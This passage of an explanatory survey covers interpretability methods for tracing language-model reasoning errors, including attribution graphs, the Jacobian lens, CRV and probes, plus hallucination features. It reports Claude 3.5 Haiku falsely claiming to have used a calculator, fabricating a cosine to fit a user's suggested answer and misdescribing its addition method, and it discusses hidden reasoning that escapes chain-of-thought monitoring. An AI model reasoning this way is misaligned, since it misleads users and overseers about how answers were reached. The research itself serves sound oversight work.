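Patching the end of "the performer of Imagine" instead recovered between 32% and 66%. These figures are generous because a question counted as recovered if patching worked for any pair of later and earlier layers, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some successes may be luck, especially where the right answer was already a close second. But luck doesn't explain why patching into the highest layers never worked. We would expect that result if the model needs the layers after the patch to finish computing the answer.

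The evidence on timing is weaker. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. The measure of when information moves is also looser for wrong answers, where blocking attention only had to change the text, than for right answers, where it had to make the answer wrong. Lateness is probably one cause of these failures, and the evidence for this is clearest in LLaMA 3 8B.

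Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical repair, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They expect asking the model to write out its reasoning to work far better. Writing probably helps for a reason similar to why back-patching does. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the first layer as ordinary text, and every layer can process it.

Models also use unwritten steps when the question is less like a database lookup. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom a doctor should check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". The attribution graph passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy which is not mentioned in the question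 or the answer. The pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

A second case was harder to interpret. The patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for acute coronary syndrome, but the listed symptoms activated them only weakly. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two possible diagnoses or was biased toward the more dangerous one. Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about here, so a model can give a good answer even when researchers cannot verify the reasoning behind it.

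### Two routes to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, whereas people usually learn to add the last digits, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues identified the features involved by running prompts for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92, for instance, should appear as a diagonal band, since many pairs add up to about 92.

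| Stage | Approximate route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the numbers | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Combines them | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The features in the middle row work like entries in a lookup table. In effect, the model has memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The two results then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

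This suggests that either route could introduce errors. Suppose for simplicity that the model always picks the number closest to its estimate that ends in the last digit it looked up. If that digit is right, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85, because 85 is closer. An error of 6 in the estimate therefore makes the answer wrong by exactly 10. If the last-digit route fails instead and the lookup returns 6, the answer becomes 96. The real features raise and lower the scores of many numbers at once, so actual errors may be less regular. The model also got this sum right, so researchers would have to test this predicted pattern on sums it gets wrong.

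The lookup features are also active on text that isn't written as arithmetic. The one for 6 plus 9 was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and the model had to predict minute 45. It was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers rise by one each year, so the model could work out that the volume appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature affected the prediction. A fault in one such feature could therefore cause mistakes in tables and citations as well as in arithmetic questions.

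In longer calculations, a model might also give an intermediate result as its answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 plus 5 make the model more likely to output "9". Other features respond to the multiplication that follows and help later layers use the 9 to get 27. If those features were too weak, the model might answer "9".

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb rather than following one algorithm. Each rule covers only some inputs, so a model's high score on one set of sums is weaker evidence that it will get other sums right than the same score would be for a calculator.

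The model's own account of its method is wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it said it had carried the 1, but they traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two routes. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training produced the addition features separately, so nothing in that process makes the explanation match the features.

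### When written reasoning misdescribes the computation

An explanation given afterwards can be wrong without affecting the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can shape it, so it could be a more reliable record. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by tracing individual numbers in the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared three cases:

| Problem in the prompt | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
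|---|---|---|
| A calculation that needs the square root of 0.64 | It worked out the root | Features for the square root of 64 led to the result |
| A calculation that needs the cosine of 23,423 | It said it had used a calculator | No sign of any calculation |
| The same cosine, with an answer of 4 suggested by the user | It gave a value of about 0.8 for the cosine | The user's 4 led to the result |

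The first chain of thought is faithful and the other two are not. The model had no calculator, so the second is false whatever happened inside. In the third, the next step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph traced the "8" in 0.8 back to the user's 4 and to the 5 in that next step. The model had worked out which cosine would produce the suggested answer:

$$\frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

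The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The model's figure was close enough to look like a rounded result, so a reader who saw only the text would have had little reason to doubt it.

The graphs show that the influence on a number comes from the number in the question in the square root problem, and from the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem. To confirm this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for "4", for "5" and for dividing by 5, and each change moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the number that the user suggested, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever answer the user had proposed. On the square root problem, the model sometimes hesitated, but it always calculated that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer.

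Changing the suggestion is a useful test because it requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone can try it on a commercial chatbot. It would not have exposed the model's false claim to have used a calculator, since that prompt contained no suggestion to change. The evidence that the model was guessing in that case is also weaker, because it rests on finding no sign of a calculation in the graph. Transcoders miss part of the computation, and the model may have used knowledge that the graph did not capture, such as the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

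Working backwards is sometimes sensible, for example when planning a rhyme. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Inhibiting the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Working backwards was a problem in the cosine example because the model chose a value to fit the answer, then presented that value as evidence for the answer.

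All three examples are artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The researchers also could not explain why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention, which the graphs do not explain.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens looks for reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out. It takes less work than attribution graphs, which need a transcoder and a trained reader, and it gives its results as words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with further tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models, released in 2025, are much newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku but not the latest.

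The lens estimates which words an internal activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. The researchers construct it like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. At each layer $\ell$, calculate how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change the final layer's residual stream at that position and every later one, $t'$.
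3. Average the results into one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

4. To read an activation, multiply it by this matrix and turn the result into a score for each token, using the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ contains the learned vectors that the model compares with the final residual stream to get its logits. Step 3 takes an average because, on a single prompt, an activation might affect a word for reasons specific to that prompt. The average captures what the activation tends to make the model output. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and treats every layer's activations as if they were in the form that the last layer uses. It works well in late layers but gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

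Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant" in the activation. Each word has its own vector in the lens. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.2 units of the "ant" vector, the swap changes these to 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 units of "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

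They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" vector might already contain some of the answer "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports Biran and colleagues' finding in older models that the bridge entity appears before the answer.

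The lens can also follow a longer calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7". On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the top-ranked reading became 21 at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the model used these values at about the same depths. If the model had answered incorrectly, a researcher could check whether 21 or 42 had failed to appear and so find the step that went wrong.

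### A small set of words that the model reasons with

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these words form something like a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory in which the brain places a few items in a shared store that many separate processes can read. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, an activation typically contains about 25 such words. They account for less than 10% of the activation's variation, but the model's reasoning depends heavily on them.

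To show this, the researchers represented each intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that implied the step. They then split each representation into the part that the lens vectors could express and the remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the first part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the lens words in later layers.

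The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens words at every position across a range of layers, except words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, while scores for judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that a model no longer has to hold a result internally once it has written it down.

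Two of the experiments show how the lens can mislead someone diagnosing a wrong answer. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers replaced this with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the answer.

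In the second experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use information that the lens does not show. If the lens does not show an expected intermediate step, the model may have failed to compute it or may have computed it in another form.

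The lens is also less reliable for numbers. The researchers tried 192 swaps that used the same word, such as "France", across different questions about capitals, languages and continents. Of these, 76 worked, rising to 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens has the wrong vectors for them. In addition, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic version can show only single-token concepts.

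Anthropic published three invited commentaries on the work, and Neel Nanda's includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at the company's request, concludes that the lens has found something significant inside models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. For tracing errors, the comparison with the brain matters little, but the range of models the method works on is important. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

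In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every token position the same weight in its average, including positions where the gradients are mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. It also calculates the gradients differently, using a method from an earlier refinement called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary. The code is public, and anyone can try the lens on the open model Qwen3.6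 27B in a browser.

### Models increasingly solve problems without writing

These tools are becoming more important because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One of its tests measured how difficult a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models that AISI tested solved problems that would take at most six minutes.

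Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found a steadier trend. Using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, puzzles and strategy as well as maths, they measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time without a chain of thought. This length, measured by how long the task takes a person, has doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The two studies use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-6 Astra's result looks higher than the trend would predict. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, also report that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

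The growth seems to come partly from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this kind of reasoning. Developers want better prediction for many other reasons, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

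A model can work on one problem while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

When a model attempts a hard problem this way and gets it wrong, readers have no written steps to check. Internal tracing is then the only way to find the faulty step, but the published examples are still very short. The calculation that ended in 49 has two intermediate results, while a 40-minute competition problem is likely to have dozens. Tracing also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for GPT-6 Astra.

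## Detecting and correcting a faulty reasoning step

A trained reader can need an hour or two to understand one attribution graph, so checking a long solution by reading its graphs is impractical. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can instead identify wrong steps from statistics of the graphs. The method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), comes from Meta and first appeared in October 2025. The study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model from 2024, because reasoning models search and backtrack, which makes single steps hard to isolate.

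### From a written step to a verdict

The method works like this:

1. Have Llama solve problems in writing, and split each solution into steps. The problems were Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.
2. Label each step as correct or incorrect. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, acts as judge. On the first two sets a program checks the step as well. If Llama starts on (3+5)*2 by writing 3 + 5 = 8, it then has to state what is left, 8*2, and the program tests whether this still equals 16. The researchers keep a label only if judge and program agree.
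3. Discard everything after the first wrong step. A later calculation can be right given the wrong numbers, and human labellers often disagreed about such cases.
4. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer and put it in that layer's place.
5. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each step, and prune it to its most influential parts.
6. Turn each graph into a list of numbers. Some summarise the whole graph, such as the count of active features and the probability of the top token. Others describe the nodes, including how strongly features are active and in which layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely it is connected and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
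7. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong, and test it on other steps.

The numbers don't include what the features mean. The classifier can detect that one feature in a late layer is unusually active, but it can't detect whether a multiplication feature is active when the problem requires addition.

### How many errors it finds

The main metric is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The best competing detectors in the study used only Llama's scores for possible next tokens.

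| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC, best competitor | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV did best on all three sets, but the last row shows that it raises too many false alarms to be usable. Out of 1,000 GSM8K steps, about 66 are wrong. To catch 63 of them, CRV also flags about 744 of the 934 correct steps. Only 8% of the flagged steps are then wrong, hardly more than the 6.6% among all steps. Even on arithmetic, where CRV does best, it raises about 32 false alarms for every error it catches.

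A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. CRV's average precision was 29% on arithmetic and 14% on GSM8K. Both are well above what guessing would score, which is the share of all steps that are wrong. The Boolean results are the least certain because their test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

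The shape of the graph mattered least for detecting errors, although Zhao and colleagues say that errors leave a "structural fingerprint" on the graph. On arithmetic, removing the shape measurements lowered AUROC only from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing the measurements of individual nodes lowered it to 88.31 and raised the false alarm rate from 37% to 49%. Most of the signal seems to come from how many features are active, how strongly they are active, and how much they influence the output.

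In another test, they built the graph at the last token before the step in question. This lowered AUROC on arithmetic to 85.95 but barely changed it on GSM8K (70.32 against 70.17). A graph from before the step can't contain the faulty calculation, so on word problems CRV may mostly be recognising points where the model is likely to go wrong. That could still be useful as a warning, though it wouldn't locate the fault.

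### No general signature of error

If every reasoning error disturbed the computation in a similar way, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on another. Zhao and colleagues trained it on each set in turn and tested it on all three. These are the AUROC scores:

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
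| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best competitor | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below a method that needs no training. This is surprising because GSM8K problems consist largely of arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 50, so what the classifier had learned was slightly misleading on the new problems. Boolean and arithmetic errors have something in common, perhaps because both involve simplifying a bracketed expression.

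Training on all three sets restored nearly all of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but on Boolean problems it recovered only about a quarter of what the classifier trained on arithmetic had lost. Because the combined classifier had seen errors of every kind it was tested on, its results show that one classifier can learn several patterns, not that all errors share one. The classifiers may also have transferred poorly because the different kinds of problems are written differently. A sentence about apples and prices probably activates different numbers of features from "14 + 7 = 21" even when both are correct, so a threshold learned on one would not suit the other.

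He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in code with *CodeCircuit*, the direct successor to CRV. They built a graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote and used GPT-4o to label the lines as right or wrong. The classifier's AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++. When they trained it on one language and tested it on another, AUROC dropped to between 53 and 62, although the tasks were equivalent. They interpret even this as evidence of universal signs of error, because the classifier beat a baseline based on the probability of the top token. That interpretation seems too generous, since the margins were only 2 to 6 points.

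Even the layout of right and wrong steps differed between the two studies. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside a wider spread of correct ones. In the code study, the correct lines clustered inside the spread of wrong ones.

The patterns are more consistent within one kind of task. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs for questions that require combining facts from several retrieved documents. They used 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets. On all three, the graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single hub. Right answers also used the middle layers more and the early layers less. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. A detector of this kind will therefore probably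 need labelled errors from each type of task.

### Two repaired calculations

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct a mistake. Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 * 14 = 98 instead of adding the inner 7 first, and finished with 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the second step, which stood out for an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation to a single feature in the last layer, strongly associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to that step and held the feature at zero, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

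The second repair corrected an error on (-(5+(4*9))). The model correctly reached 41, but then treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it write −1 * 41 = −41 instead.

The first repair shows that this model's mistake on this problem depended on that feature, since the error disappeared when the feature was switched off. It is much weaker evidence about why the model started to multiply too early. No MLP or attention layer comes after the last one, so a feature there can affect only the scores of the next token. Switching it off probably just made "Multiply" a less likely way to begin the step, and once the model had written "Add", it could continue correctly. The cause of the early multiplication is further back in the model's computation.

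The two repairs don't suggest a general remedy either. One weakens a multiplication feature and the other strengthens one, so no fixed setting would have corrected both. The researchers also already knew which operation each step required. They call the result a proof of concept. They report no failed attempts, and they didn't test whether switching off some other active feature would have worked as well.

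He and colleagues give one more example. Gemma had written a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but had set the upper limit to `mid` instead of `mid - 1`. This can make the program loop forever. Zeroing a single middle-layer feature produced the right line. Finding a cause in a middle layer is more informative than finding one in the last layer, but describing the feature as a "greedy matching" shortcut is the researchers' interpretation. We can't tell from three hand-picked repairs how often the approach would work or how many correct steps it would spoil.

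### Probes are cheaper and may be better

Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read only a model's outputs or activations. They present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical verifier. Someone who only wants to know which steps are wrong would start with a probe, which reads the activations directly.

Probes did badly in their study, with AUROC between 53 and 56 on all three sets. The probes were probably weak, since they read an average over all the tokens in a step, which can blur a signal that appears at one token. On two of the three sets, the probes did best at the first layer, before the model has computed anything from its token embeddings.

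Probes aimed at a particular token have done far better on simple sums. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. Their probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. Trained only on bare sums, they were still about 85% accurate on the steps of GSM8K problems that need only addition. Half of the test cases were errors and the steps had a fixed format, so these figures are not comparable with CRV's. But they show that a signal of error found in bare sums carries over to word problems, at least for addition.

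In the same study, correcting errors was much harder than detecting them. When the probe flagged a step, the researchers added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the step. This fixed about 21 of the 178 errors the probe had caught. All 22 correct steps that the probe had flagged by mistake stayed correct.

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a larger probe on steps from many kinds of maths problem. The probe, a transformer with under 10 million parameters, reads the activations from all layers at every token of a step. On GSM8K solutions by Qwen3 8B, its average precision was 67%, where guessing would score 6%. CRV scored 14% on the same problems with a similar share of errors. The model and the judge were different, and Ni and colleagues don't describe discarding the steps that follow a first error, and those steps may be easier to catch.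 Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether building graphs makes detection more accurate.

The probe also worked on tasks it had not been trained on. It averaged 67% on planning and general-knowledge questions, compared with 60% for the best process reward model. Process reward models are separate language models trained to grade reasoning steps, and those in this comparison were up to 810 times larger than the probe.

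The probe also works on reasoning models, though less well. On the long reasoning of Qwen3 32B, it averaged 63% on maths, compared with 75% for the best reward model, but it was slightly ahead on the other tasks.

Better detection has so far raised accuracy modestly. Qwen3 8B answered 59.8% of questions correctly across eight benchmarks. When it wrote several solutions to each question and the probe chose among them, accuracy rose to at most 62.8%. Perfect choices would have given 72.1%, so the probe achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B in reasoning mode, the probe raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%, but choosing the solution that the model had assigned the highest probability worked equally well.

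Finding the first wrong step in a solution is harder still. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested four detectors on solutions by seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their score combines the share of correct solutions that a detector leaves unflagged with the share of wrong solutions in which it flags the true first error before anything else. No detector scored above 0.35, which is the score for managing 35% on both. A version of ReProbe that reads only the last layer scored 0.29, and it reached 0.35 when the researchers added a measure from a different kind of internal graph, in which the connections are attention weights. The measure compares each connection with its neighbours, so it can indicate a weak link between strong ones. It adds 18% to the time the model takes to process the text, a tiny overhead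 next to CRV's. But the gain depended on the detector, and for one simpler probe it was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Graphs of the written reasoning

Neither CRV nor *CodeCircuit* covers the long reasoning of current reasoning models, which can run to thousands of tokens and would need a new graph for every step. Some researchers instead build a graph from the text, with a node for each step and connections showing which steps depend on which. This requires no access to the model's internals.

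Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, made graphs of the reasoning steps of three open reasoning models answering graduate-level science questions. A language model read the steps and labelled the connections between them, for example as an inference or a repetition. A classifier that saw only the graph, without the text, predicted whether the final answer was right with 65% to 71% accuracy, compared with 58% to 66% for a simple baseline. Wrong solutions tended to contain steps that merged many lines of thought at once. But a similar classifier trained to find the false steps themselves recognised only about 8% of them. The structure of an argument can show that it is disorganised, but gives almost no sign of a false statement in a well-organised argument.

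Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, kept the meaning of each step in the graph and connected steps that support or contradict each other. Their classifier predicted whether final answers were correct with 77% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on programming problems (88%) and worse on competition maths (72%). When they replaced the meaning of the steps with facts about their position in the graph, accuracy fell to 53–55%. Banfi and colleagues found structure alone more informative, possibly because their labels for the connections preserve some of the steps' meaning.

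Both of these classifiers judge a whole solution, which makes them less useful for finding the faulty step. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) looks for individual faulty steps by comparing the graphs of several solutions to the same problem and treating the steps on which they disagree as doubtful. Correct solutions shared more of their structure with one another than incorrect ones did. However, the method will miss a mistake that the model makes every time, because the solutions will agree on it. Like every method that uses only the text, it also can't detect an error in a step that the model didn't write down or described inaccurately.

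## Finding why a model invents a fact

When a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong, it usually just states a date, so there are no reasoning steps to check. To invent a fact, a model must both fail to produce the right answer and fail to abstain. It may not produce the right answer because it never learned the fact, can't retrieve it, gives a more common fact instead, or doesn't use a document that contains it. A different mechanism determines whether it abstains, and researchers have traced that mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

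### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that led to the first token of that apology. Features for sports pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features active on any chat-style prompt, so the model seems to decline by default. They are strengthened by "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

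Something must switch this default off when the model does know the answer. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited them. Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly:

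| Question | Normal answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate the "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes says "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unfamiliar name" | Still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
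| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Strongly inhibit the "known" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy answer was the only hallucination that occurred without intervention. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field by other researchers. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Most likely, the model recognised Karpathy's name, and this suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to name. Once it had started to answer, a well-known deep learning paper was a sensible guess.

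This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations the mechanism causes. The natural example is a single prompt, and the changes needed to get interesting effects were large compared with the features' normal activations. The failure to make the model decline to answer about Jordan also suggests the graph is missing part of the mechanism.

### Similar features in open models

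Some months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar check in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the 2B and 9B versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they ran a sparse autoencoder on the last token of each name and scored each feature by

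$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities of that kind on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a general feature, they took the one whose worst score across the four types of entity was highest, and they found a "known" feature in the same way.

The best features were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 of 26 in the 2B model. The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active more often and the "known" feature less often, as expected.

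Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2B model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, while raising the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. Altering the weights so that no component could write the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Since the autoencoders came from the base model, which was not trained as an assistant, fine-tuning probably taught the model to decline by reusing an existing signal for unfamiliar names. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extended the test to Arabic, where steering worked even when the model had the fact wrong.

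Raising the "unknown" feature also made Gemma decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, whereas a similar change failed in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference may come from the strength of the steering, since the vector added to Gemma's residual stream was about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. It may also come from the features, which the two studies obtained in different ways.

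In this study, an entity counts as known if the model gets two facts about it right, even if the model lacks the fact that someone later asks for. The features therefore detect whether a name is familiar, which limits their use for diagnosis. In the Karpathy case, the model seems to have recognized the name without knowing the relevant fact.

To find a signal closer to the error, Ferrando and colleagues took cases where a chat model did answer and compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 73.2%. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the feature still doesn't separate many wrong answers from right ones. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

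### Missing knowledge and failed selection

The check on names helps explain why a model answers, but researchers also want to know why the model didn't produce the right fact. Earlier studies found that models recall facts in two steps. For the prompt "The official language of France is", the lower MLP layers first add facts about France at the last token of the country's name. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the fact the prompt asks for, here "French". *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether either step could fail while the other worked.

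They gave three models about 80,000 prompts of this kind. At the last token of the subject's name, they used the logit lens to convert each MLP layer's output into token scores. If the right answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama 2), they classed the error as a failure to enrich the subject with knowledge. If it did, the model had apparently retrieved the answer but failed to select it.

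| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from missing knowledge | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

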